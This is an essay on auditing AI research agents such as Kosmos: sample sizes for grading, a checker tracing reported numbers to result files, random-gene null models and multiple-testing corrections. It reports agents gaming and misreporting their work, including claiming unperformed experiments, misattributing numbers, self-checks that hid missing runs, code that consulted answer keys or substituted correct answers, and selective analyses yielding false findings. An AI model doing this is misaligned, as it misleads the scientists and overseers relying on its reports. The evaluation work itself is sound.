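Kosmos named ten flippase genes whose activity fell. If it had given the wrong figures for five of them, the argument would be weaker but could survive. If the whole decline had come from poorer tissue samples in the older mice, the explanation would have no basis. But experts grading the statements one by one could still pass most of the others. The claim about the immune cells and the description of the signal would still be correct. Even the inference could pass, because graders of interpretations assumed that the surrounding results were right.

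The argument needs at least two data-analysis results, one fact from the literature and one inference. At Kosmos's average rates, and with independent errors, all four would hold in about 35% of cases:

0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 ≈ 0.35

Edison selected this finding for publication and tested it on other data, so its chances are better than that, but a new narrative of the same shape has not been through that selection. To address this, evaluators could mark before grading which claims a narrative's conclusion depends on, and report the accuracy of those claims separately.

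### How many statements to grade

To get a margin of five points either way, an evaluator needs about

1.96² × 0.794 × 0.206 / 0.05² ≈ 252

independent statements, two and a half times as many as Edison used. For the same margin on interpretations alone, the number is 375, about 20 times as many as the experts graded. Interpretations need more because a share near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 80%.

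The evaluator must then multiply by the design effect, which depends on how many statements come from each report. With r at 0.05, the requirements are:

| Statements graded per report | Design effect | Statements needed | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 2.65 | 666 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 365 | 37 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 302 | 61 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 252 | 252 |

However many statements the experts graded from the same three reports, those statements would count for at most 3/0.05 = 60 independent ones, which leaves a margin of error of about ten points. A margin of five points requires at least 13 reports, and in practice more.

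Checking ten statements from each of 37 reports is probably a sensible compromise. Compared with checking 34 statements from each of 20 reports, it requires 17 more runs, which would have cost $3,400 at Kosmos's launch price of $200 each, but leaves about 300 fewer statements to check. If slightly over half of those are data analyses that take an expert two hours each, this saves more than 300 hours of work. Experts would spend some of that time learning 17 more datasets, so the advantage shrinks if the datasets are complicated. The additional reports could also cover fields that the first 20 don't.

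### Comparing two systems

Suppose a rival system scored 90 out of 102 (88.2%) in a separate evaluation. Its score would be nine points higher than Kosmos's, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +19 points. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparisons would give the rival about a 95% chance of being more accurate. With a design effect of 2.65 for both systems, that chance would fall to roughly 85%.

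Detecting small differences takes large samples. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, uses sample sizes that give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size. At that level, by the standard formula for two proportions, detecting a ten-point improvement over Kosmos would take about 200 independent statements from each system, and detecting a five-point improvement would take more than 900. Two evaluations of 102 statements each could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

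Testing both systems on the same datasets reduces the standard error of the difference between their accuracies. When two models answer the same benchmark questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference in score on each question, so that the difficulty of the questions cancels out. Two data-analysis agents will write different statements about the same data, so an evaluator can't match their statements one by one. But the evaluator can give both agents the same datasets and objectives, calculate each agent's accuracy on each dataset, and analyse the differences. If each agent's average accuracy has a standard error of five points, the difference between them has a standard error of about seven points when the agents are tested on unrelated datasets. It falls to five points when the datasets are the same and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5.

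The evaluator should also use the same mix of statement types when calculating both systems' averages. A system that is right on 80% of data-analysis statements, 78% of literature statements and 50% of interpretations is worse than Kosmos on every type. It would still score 78% overall if 80% of its statements were data analysis, 15% literature and 5% interpretation. Kosmos would score 68% on a report that was 60% interpretation, so the weaker system would score ten points higher only because a smaller share of its statements were interpretations.

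The same people should grade both systems' statements without knowing which system wrote them, and the same rule for splitting sentences should apply to both. The number of statements also matters. An agent that makes ten safe claims with 90% accuracy gets nine right, while a Kosmos narrative contains about 20 correct claims and five wrong ones. Which is more useful depends on how much work it takes the scientist to find the five wrong claims.

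## Tracing each number to the experiment that produced it

An easy way to start looking for wrong claims is to search the agent's own files. Every number in a report should come from some experiment, and a program can search thousands of files far faster than an expert can redo one analysis. Searching by hand is often impractical. *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) describes one experiment in which a system of AI agents left 4,632 files in 100 analysis folders, too many for the researchers to check exhaustively.

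But a number can appear in the agent's files and still be used incorrectly in the report. Suppose the report on the invented study of mouse diets says protein P rose by 12%, when protein Q rose by 12% and protein P by only 3%. A search of the files for "12%" would still find a match. Such a number is misattributed, meaning it comes from a different experiment, metric or run than the report says. False matches are more likely in large collections of files, where almost any plausible value will match something among thousands of results, settings and timings.

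### Into the Unknown

Measuring how often this happens requires agent-written reports and the files behind them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides both. Its benchmark consists of 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a successful one would have to show. Nine AI agents attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, worked without a time limit, and submitted a new paper, its code and the logs of its experiments.

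For each paper, the agent had to describe the work honestly (integrity), supply all the required material (completeness), and produce a result that met the standard the scientist set (sufficiency). The integrity criteria included whether the numbers trace to the logs, whether the method in the paper matches the code, and whether the agent used data during development that it should have saved for the final test. The agents knew these rules in advance.

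OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times, and a paper passed a criterion if at least three of the gradings passed it. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed the integrity check. One of those was also complete, and none of the 135 met the scientist's standard. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. None of the 90 papers by the other six agents passed. GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers and had the most passes, which is a good reason to have someone else check the grades.

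Of the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 had a mismatch between paper and code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented results typed directly into the code as if the program had computed them.

The 21 out of 135 does not measure statement accuracy, because a single failed criterion was enough to fail a paper, even a mostly honest one. The judge applied about 18 integrity criteria to each paper and failed papers on about a fifth of them.

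The agents also checked their own papers, but Lee and colleagues found overly lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 runs whose records they examined. In one of the 58, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. Its program for checking completion took the list of required experiments from that schedule, so it reported 41 of 41 finished even though four planned experiments were missing. On another problem, an agent recomputed 105 averages from its raw logs and found no mismatches, but its paper also failed the integrity check. Comparing a summary with the logs cannot show whether the paper describes the experiments correctly.

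### Misattributed or invented?

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-analysed all 540 of the judge's gradings by criterion to find what kind of error lay behind these failures. Papers most often failed the criteria that compare the text with the work. Of the verdicts on whether the code matched the paper, 52% were failures, compared with 38% for whether numbers were traceable and 1% for typed-in results. The judge's explanations describe fairly ordinary discrepancies, such as claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

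Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result in the files gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
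| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | A setting, or a mistake in extracting the number | 45 |

Leaving out the 45 that were not claims, 53 of 211 numbers were unsupported, and 47 of those 53 had the wrong source. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had verified. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers had the wrong source. Their weighted figures also imply that between 23% and 31% of all numerical claims in these papers were unsupported.

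Some of the mistakes have an obvious origin. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score came from the existing method that the new one was supposed to beat. Another gave 0.045 as a technique's average error, but that number was the standard deviation (a measure of spread) from a different experiment. A third reported the result of a single repetition as the average of three.

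Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents in this benchmark typically fail by misattributing real numbers rather than inventing them. The examples support this, but the four-in-five figure is weaker evidence than it looks. When they slightly altered real numbers from the papers and searched the files for the altered values, about 88% matched something. An invented number would probably match about as often, and the annotators would then have labeled it "wrong source". Most unsupported numbers would therefore look misattributed even if agents had invented all of them.

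The kind of match is therefore more informative than whether a match exists. A standard deviation in place of an average suggests a copying mistake. But one paper reported that its method multiplied the number of a certain quantum operation by 1.57, and the match in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The agent probably didn't copy the figure from there, and may have calculated it without saving the result or made it up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention only "a few" matches with unrelated lines and do not count each kind of error, so the share of copying mistakes is uncertain. Some of the six numbers with no match were quoted from earlier papers, so a missing match doesn't show that the agent made a number up.

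A reported number is unsupported whether the agent attributed it to the wrong experiment or invented it, but the repair differs. The correct value for a misattributed number may already be elsewhere in the files, while replacing an invented one may require a new experiment.

### How the checker works

A plain search for the value accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the study's two samples and 95% in the other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also tests whether a matching entry describes the right quantity. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it gives the same result every time.

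The checker extracts each number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with its context. The context is the surrounding 160 characters in running text, or the row label, column heading and caption in a table. The checker also lists the numbers in the agent's result files, each with its own context, such as a column heading or the name under which a program saved the value. This second list excludes numbers from the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number can appear in the notes without an experiment having produced it.

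The first test is whether the values match. A file entry matches if it rounds to the reported number at the precision the paper uses. For a number with d decimal places, this means

|file value − reported value| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, the checker also tries multiplying the file value by 100, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. It excludes matches in bulk data, such as tables with hundreds of rows, because summary results rarely come from such data.

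Next, the checker compares the words around the reported number with those attached to each matching entry. If C is the set of words around the number and E the set attached to the entry, the score is

score = |C ∩ E| / ( √|C ∪ E| × √|C| )

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in the two sets combined. If the sentence has 12 relevant words, the entry has five, and they share four, the score is 4 / (√13 × √12), or about 0.32. The checker keeps the highest-scoring entry and requires a score of at least 0.12. This threshold is low, since two shared words would be enough to meet it in this example.

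The checker then guards against coincidence by repeating the search with ten decoys. These are false values that differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

and requires p to be at most 0.1. Since even one such decoy gives 2/11, or 0.18, the reported number has to beat all ten.

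A number gets the verdict "certified" if it passes both the word and decoy tests, "unattributed" if it has a match but fails either test, and "untraced" if it has no match outside the bulk data. Certified numbers are probably traceable. Numbers with either of the other two verdicts are uncertain, but not necessarily false.

For example, one paper in the study reports that half-chain entropy, which measures how strongly the two halves of a simulated quantum system are linked, rises to 0.8749 bits. The better of two matching entries in the files is 0.87487, saved as "half_chain_entropy_bits". It differs from the reported value by 0.00003, within the permitted 0.00005, and its words give a score of 0.38. None of the decoys scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. The human annotators also labelled it traceable.

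The other paper reports a result of 0.1000 for a model that works from raw sensor data. This value matches 24 entries, so a plain search would accept it. But the highest-scoring match, at only 0.11, is a configuration setting chosen before the experiment. The checker leaves the number unattributed, and the annotators labelled it "wrong source". The decision was close, since one or two more shared words could have raised the score above the 0.12 threshold.

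### What the checker found and missed

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling any numbers. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims, and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84 to 97%). In eight papers that they drew after finishing the checker, it was right on 27 of 29. But it certified only about 23% of the claims in those papers, after correction for the extra verifiable numbers in the sample.

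The word comparison is the most effective check against misattribution. Among numbers that matched something outside the bulk data, 77% were traceable, and requiring a sufficient word score raised this to 92%. Adding the decoy test did not raise it further and reduced the number of traceable claims that the checker could certify. However, the decoy test cut the share of deliberately false values that the checker would certify from 19% to 1.3%. It is therefore mainly useful against invented numbers, which were rare or hard to recognise in the labelled sample.

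"Not verified" should not be read as "false", because most claims that the checker does not certify are still traceable. In the later sample, 19 of 31 uncertified claims were traceable (57% after weighting), and in the earlier one, 61 of 95 were (72% after weighting). Treating all 126 as errors would catch 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers (87% recall) but wrongly reject 80 traceable ones (37% precision).

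Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13 of them, it had found the right entry, but the word score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and much of its wording described the others. For 18, another entry, often a log line or something with a generic name, scored higher. For the remaining six, decoys did equally well because the files contained many similar results. All of these problems would be less likely if the agent gave its results descriptive names.

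The human labels are imperfect too. Two of the study's authors labelled the numbers without seeing the checker's verdicts, and they agreed on 45 of the 48 that both labelled. But four of the labels behind that figure were revisions one annotator made after a consistency review with an AI assistant. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original answers, 15 labels stayed the same and the other five all moved towards "wrong source", so the true share of traceable numbers may be slightly lower than reported.

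The checker also skips whole numbers, so it would not examine the claims of 400 rounds of training or ten repetitions. It would miss some Kosmos claims for the same reason, including that of a power law in seven of eight datasets. A checker can also miss numbers written as words. In the *Into the Unknown* runs, one agent wrote a program to catch outdated figures in its own paper, but the program looked for digits and missed an outdated "three".

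A certified number can also come from a bad analysis. The carnosine correlation that an expert refuted was probably in Kosmos's notebook under the right name, so the checker would have accepted it.

Kosmos links each statement to a particular notebook or paper, which is an advantage for this kind of check. A checker could search only the linked notebook, which would remove most accidental matches. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker would first need adapting, since it reads papers in the typesetting language LaTeX and result files in a few simple formats.

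### Applying it to whole papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on as many of the benchmark's papers as they could. It completed 99 papers with suitable numbers, which contained 14,577 such numbers, or about 147 per paper. Most of the other papers had result files that were too large to check. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents.

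Part of this gap probably reflects how agents name their results. Overall, the checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers. If 92% of the numbers it certified in Astra's papers are traceable, it must have certified at least 70% of the traceable numbers there, so Astra's files must be unusually easy for it to match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the checker works equally well for all agents, because it certified about half of the traceable numbers in their labelled sample both for Sol and for the other agents combined, but that comparison does not separate out Astra. The checker also completed only four of Astra's 15 papers, which had about 28 numbers each.

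Claude Opus 5.5's results show why an overall integrity score can mislead. The judge passed its papers on about 93% of the integrity criteria, nearly the same share as for Sol's papers, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in them. The judge had an average of only 2.4 traceability criteria per paper, so it could easily have confirmed a few headline results and left more than a hundred other numbers unchecked. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while others were not in any file. The sample is too small to establish which was more common.

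### Using a language model as well

A language model can judge meaning as well as shared words, so it might recognise traceable numbers that the checker misses. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the text around each number and the three closest matches from the files. The model accepted about 95% of the traceable numbers. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven.

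On the 129 claims not used to tune either method, the model and the checker were each right about 89% of the time when they accepted a claim. The model accepted 102 claims, of which 91 were traceable, and the checker accepted 57, of which 51 were traceable. The model let more errors through (11, compared with 6) because it accepted many more claims.

The two methods are most useful together. The published totals imply this breakdown:

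| Checker | Language model | Claims | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Accepted | 52 | 51 |
| Not certified | Accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Certified | Rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Rejected | 22 | 3 |

Numbers that both methods accepted were almost always traceable, while those the model rejected were usually unsupported, even if the checker had certified them. A person with little time could start with the 27 numbers that the model rejected and find 24 of the 35 unsupported ones. Checking the 50 that only the model accepted would find another ten. Skipping the other 52 of the 129 claims would miss only one unsupported number.

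These proportions would differ somewhat in an ordinary paper, because the sample contained extra certified numbers. The model also depended on the checker to find the three candidate entries, so it could not recognise a correct source missing from the list.

### A second judge for the same papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested the benchmark's verdicts by having Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria as GPT-6 Astra. Astra had passed six of the 30 on integrity, and Opus 5.5 passed 12. The two models disagreed on eight papers. Opus 5.5 passed seven that Astra had failed, and failed one that Astra had passed.

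With only eight disagreements, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The individual criteria give stronger evidence that Opus 5.5 was more lenient. On average, the share of criteria it marked as failed was 5.4 percentage points lower than the other judge's (p = 0.014). It was most lenient towards papers by Anthropic's models, the family it belongs to, but the sample was too small to show that this was favouritism. Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's models and the most in papers by models with publicly available weights.

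Nobody determined which judge was right where they disagreed. Astra gave the same integrity verdict in all four gradings for 124 of the 135 papers, but it could have repeated the same mistakes each time. Lee and colleagues had asked scientists about the papers' goals, weaknesses and quality, which helps evaluate the judge, but the scientists did not regrade the papers on the integrity criteria. The 21 passes out of 135 should therefore be reported as Astra's verdict. A different judge could pass noticeably more of the same papers.

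### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

An agent can also record the source of each number while it works, so that nobody has to reconstruct the link afterwards. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions, includes such a record for its own results, with a file and location for every numerical claim. A program confirmed that the values at those locations match the stored results, but an independent person had yet to approve the entries. Human approval still matters because comparing two values does not test whether the sentence describes them correctly.

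*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, describes an experiment in which AI agents kept a much larger ledger. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies (Torres, *No. 036*, 2026). Their ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to output files (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026).

Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that those findings followed from the recorded results, but it doesn't measure the error rate across all 1.92 million links. Maier also gives no count of misattributed numbers that the ledger caught.

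Maier's examples show that a ledger can miss faults in the code that produced a number. Agents in one laboratory founded a journal, and its agent editor read the code behind three submissions. In the first, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In the second, the instructions gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The numbers in all three submissions could still match their output files exactly.

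After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission and found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant. A ledger could have linked the 91.7% figure to the right file without revealing the leak.

The agents also misread results they had recorded correctly. They once plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in an AI system's ability to improve itself. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Tracing the numbers in those abstracts would not have exposed the mistake.

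## Testing claims against chance: an outside audit in radiation biology

A number can be traced to the right notebook and still be a product of chance. An auditor can check for this by comparing the claimed effect with a null model, a simulation of the results that chance alone would give. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) did this for Kosmos in the month of its release. They used the same public datasets to recalculate the evidence for three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. One hypothesis gave separate roles to two genes, so there were four claims to test.

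| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | ρ = −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| OGT predicts the strength of a repressed gene module | 16 cell lines | r = 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts the strength of an induced gene module | 16 cell lines | r = 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
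| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% | Uncertain |
| | | Log hazard ratio 0.899 | 37.38% | |

Nusrat and Nusrat call the first claim "refuted" and the last "ambiguous", which correspond to false and uncertain.

### Random genes as a yardstick

The first claim concerned p53, a protein that switches on protective genes when radiation damages a cell's DNA. Kosmos proposed that the activity of a cell's DNA-damage genes before irradiation predicts how strongly p53 responds. For each of four human cell lines, Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of the five damage genes Kosmos had named. They also averaged the change in activity of nine genes that p53 controls, six hours after irradiation. They then ranked the cell lines by each average and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 for opposite orders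 to 1 for identical ones. ρ was −0.40, so lines with more active damage genes tended to respond slightly less.

To estimate what correlation chance alone would produce, the auditors drew five genes at random from the same dataset, averaged them, and correlated that average with the same p53 responses. They repeated this 10,000 times. The empirical p-value is the share of random sets whose correlation was at least as far from zero as that of the genes Kosmos had chosen. It was 0.756, or about three random sets in four. For the other claims, they used 10,000 random single genes and 5,000 random sets of 12 genes.

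An ordinary p-value would have been simpler, but it can mislead when many genes carry the same signal. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) showed how misleading it can be in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. A signature is a set of genes whose combined activity serves as a marker. In 295 breast cancer patients, a signature of the effects of laughing after a meal significantly predicted survival, as did one from the brains of mice that had lost fights with other mice. Of the signatures they made from randomly drawn genes, 77% predicted survival at p < 0.05.

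Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and 58% of the genes in the dataset rose or fell with tumour growth, so almost any average of several genes contains some information about growth. An ordinary p-value measures the evidence against the hypothesis that a signature has no link with survival, and in this dataset most genes, taken together, had such a link. A random-gene null is a stricter test, because only the best 5% of random signatures can pass. About 40% of the 47 published breast cancer signatures that Venet and colleagues examined passed it.

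The random-gene null is stricter because it tests a different claim, that these genes are more closely related to the outcome than other genes are. To test whether they are related to it at all, an auditor can shuffle the outcomes among the patients and leave the gene data unchanged. According to *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis*, researchers often prefer this second method because it fits the usual question better. Drawing random genes also treats genes as independent, although real genes work in groups. As a result, a set may stand out merely because its members are correlated, according to the review *Gene Set Analysis*. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that treating genes as interchangeable is an oversimplification. They matched the sizes of the sets, and suggest that future nulls should also match how active the genes are or how many connections they have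 in gene networks.

### What four cell lines can show

The verdict of "false" on the first claim does not hold up, because four cell lines are too few. Spearman's correlation depends on the difference d between each line's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With n = 4, this simplifies to ρ = 1 − Σd²/10. Four lines can come in only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Two of them give a correlation of 1 or −1, six give 0.8 or −0.8, two give 0.6 or −0.6, and eight give 0.4 or −0.4. Altogether, 18 of the 24 orders give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. If all orders are equally likely, the exact p-value is 18/24 = 0.75, almost the same as the 0.756 from random genes. (Nusrat and Nusrat also give an ordinary p-value of about 0.60, which matches a common approximation that is unreliable in such a small sample.)

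With four lines, even a perfect correlation would have had a two-sided p-value of 2/24 = 0.083, so the claim would have failed a test at the 5% level whether it was true or not. It is therefore better described as "not shown" than as "false". The observed correlation was negative, which counts slightly against a strong positive relationship, but 8 of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation of exactly 0.4 or −0.4.

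A fifth cell line would barely have helped, since only a perfect order would then be significant. An auditor would need about 30 lines to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The same limitation applies to Kosmos's analysis. Kosmos had no more data than its auditors but still presented the link as an interesting discovery.

### Two genes in 16 cell lines

The second hypothesis concerned breast cancer cells 24 hours after irradiation. Kosmos proposed that the genes OGT and CDO1 predict how strongly certain modules (groups of genes that change together) respond. Nusrat and Nusrat took the 250 genes whose response varied most across 16 cell lines and sorted them into three groups. They called the group with the largest average fall the repressed module and the one with the largest average rise the induced module.

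OGT's activity before irradiation correlated with the repressed module at 0.23, and 34.1% of random genes correlated at least as strongly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.65, so the data are compatible with either no link or a fairly strong one. The auditors also rebuilt the modules and do not report how many genes these shared with the ones Kosmos used. Given both limitations, "not supported" is the right wording for the result.

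CDO1 did much better. Its correlation with the induced module was 0.70, with an interval of about 0.31 to 0.89, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched it. The ordinary p-value for this correlation is about 0.0025, not far from the empirical 0.0039, which suggests that a signal shared by many genes was not a serious problem.

However, 0.0039 is the right p-value only if Kosmos picked CDO1 before looking at the correlations. If the dataset covers 20,000 genes, about 78 of them would do as well as CDO1, and a search through the full list would find them. Suppose Kosmos screened k genes with no real connection to the module. If the genes are independent, the chance that at least one of them would match CDO1 is:

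1 − (1 − 0.0039)ᵏ

This chance is 5% for 13 genes, 32% for 100 and 98% for 1,000. Nusrat and Nusrat think that Kosmos also drew on published work about metabolism and stress, which would have narrowed the search. But they don't say how many genes it considered, so it is hard to tell how surprising the result is.

Kosmos had also described the two genes as upstream regulators, meaning that they help control the response, but a correlation cannot show that. The induced module was most prominent in the basal-like subtype of breast cancer cells, so a gene that is more active in that subtype would correlate with the module even if it did not control it. The claim about CDO1 is still the best supported of the four, but the evidence supports only an association.

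### The prostate signature and its scale

The last claim was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of the 12 genes to give each of 248 patients a score, then measured the score's performance with the concordance index and the hazard ratio. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapses first, and guessing gives 0.5. The 12-gene signature reached 0.613, and 83 of the 5,000 random signatures did at least as well (p = 0.0166). The hazard ratio is the factor by which the rate of relapse rises when the score increases by one unit. It was 2.46 (log hazard ratio 0.899), and 37.38% of random signatures had a log hazard ratio at least as far from zero.

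Because the signature passed one test and failed the other, Nusrat and Nusrat called the result ambiguous. But the second test is probably invalid, because a hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score. Halving every patient's score would double the log hazard ratio but leave the order of the patients, and therefore the concordance, unchanged. Hazard ratios can be compared fairly across signatures only after standardising each score by dividing it by its standard deviation. Nusrat and Nusrat describe the score as a plain average and mention no standardisation.

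The difference can be large. Suppose every gene has a standard deviation of 1. The average of 12 independent genes then has a standard deviation of 0.29, but if the genes typically have a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.60. A signature whose genes rise and fall together would therefore have about half the log hazard ratio of a random set that predicts relapse equally well. Random sets of genes that hardly vary between patients would also have inflated hazard ratios. This would explain how the same signature beat 98% of random sets on concordance but only 63% on the hazard ratio.

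The tests also differ in a smaller way. The auditors counted only random signatures that did better in the same direction for concordance, but they counted both directions for the hazard ratio. Doubling the concordance p-value to allow for this gives about 0.033, which still passes.

"Uncertain" is still a fair verdict, because Nusrat and Nusrat do not explain how Kosmos chose the 12 genes, and neither test accounts for that choice. If Kosmos chose them because they predicted relapse in these 248 patients, they had an advantage over random genes from the start. A fair null would put random genes through the same selection. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes such a null, in which more than five million random signatures went through the same procedure as the real one. Of these, 1,138 significantly predicted outcomes in each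 of three groups of patients, but none did in a fourth.

The auditors suspect that the 12 genes mostly reflect how fast the tumours grow. They could have tested this by adjusting for growth, as Venet and colleagues did. When those researchers removed the part of each gene's activity that followed a set of known growth markers, most published signatures lost nearly all their power to predict survival.

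Opinions differ on how much it matters if random gene sets predict well. *Limitations of Explainability for Established Prognostic Biomarkers of Prostate Cancer* reports that some random sets with no biological overlap with established signatures predicted about as well, and concludes that none of the signatures it examined has a sensible biological interpretation. That standard is much stricter than the usual 5% rule, and Kosmos's signature would fail it because 83 random sets matched it. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* replies to Venet and colleagues that a random signature may succeed in one group of patients but will fail in others, so a signature that keeps working across groups deserves some trust. Both views can be right, because a signature may predict relapse reliably, and so be useful to doctors, without revealing anything about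 the disease beyond how fast it grows.

### A checklist and a score of one in four

From this work, Nusrat and Nusrat derive a four-step procedure for auditing AI-generated science:

1. Word each claim so that data could show it to be false.
2. Choose a statistical test that directly addresses the claim.
3. Build a null distribution suited to the field, by randomisation or simulation.
4. Set thresholds, and classify the claim as supported, refuted or inconclusive by its position relative to the null.

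The fourth step is the weak point. A result in the middle of the null distribution can mean either that the claim is false or that there are too few data to tell, and its position alone does not show which. An auditor should therefore work out before testing whether any possible result could support the claim. For the p53 hypothesis, counting the 24 orders would have been enough to settle this. The checklist also has no step for finding out how many other claims the system tried first.

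Nusrat and Nusrat report one success in three hypotheses, since they treat CDO1 as the success of the second one. Counting individual claims gives one in four. Wilson's 95% interval for one in four runs from 5% to 70%, so the audit provides little information about how often Kosmos is right in general. The result also isn't comparable with the 79.4% from Edison's evaluation, because most of the 102 statements in that evaluation were smaller and easier claims than a new hypothesis about biology.

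### Searching across 166 rollouts

If each of the 166 data-analysis rollouts in an average Kosmos run tested one effect that did not exist, at the 5% level, about eight would still produce a significant result:

166 × 0.05 = 8.3

A discovery narrative draws on about eight rollouts, so a run with nothing to find could still produce enough for one, and a reader would not see the roughly 158 rollouts that failed. Such a run would also have a 48% chance that at least one of its 166 rollouts had a p-value as small as CDO1's. These figures are rough, since many rollouts run several tests and others only describe the data.

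One of Kosmos's published findings shows how a single analysis can produce a significant result by chance. Kosmos was studying five genes near a DNA variant linked to type 2 diabetes, together with 12 regulatory proteins whose binding the variant might disrupt. Mitchener and colleagues report that it searched several databases for links between the genes and the proteins and found one significant link, that the protein ATF3 regulates two of the five genes (p = 0.042). Another database entry linked ATF3 to a third gene, but with a p-value of 0.31. Kosmos then included ATF3 in its proposed mechanism of protection against diabetes. If the 12 proteins had no real connection to the genes and each had one independent test, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. Mitchener and colleagues do not say whether the 0.042 allows for the number of tests. Their later checks supported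 the role of one of the genes, but none of the checks they describe concerned ATF3.

An experiment with simulated data shows how strong this selection can be. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) invented a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They gave AI agents the data and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". The agents could choose among nine outcomes, each measured twice, and could restrict the analysis to part of the sample. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of the simulated datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

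The false findings came from the choice of which analysis to report, not from faulty code. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's finished analyses on new datasets without any effect, only about 4 to 6% came out significant, which is roughly the rate expected by chance. An expert who checked such a finding by repeating the analysis on the original data, as Edison's graders did, would get the same result and mark the finding as supported.

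The request for a compelling finding encouraged selection, so the rates may be lower under a neutral instruction. But requiring a system to end each run with several discoveries encourages similar selection.

### Correcting for the search

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 166 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.05/166, or about 0.0003. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but also discards many real effects.

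A scientist who can accept a few errors may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × 0.05 / m

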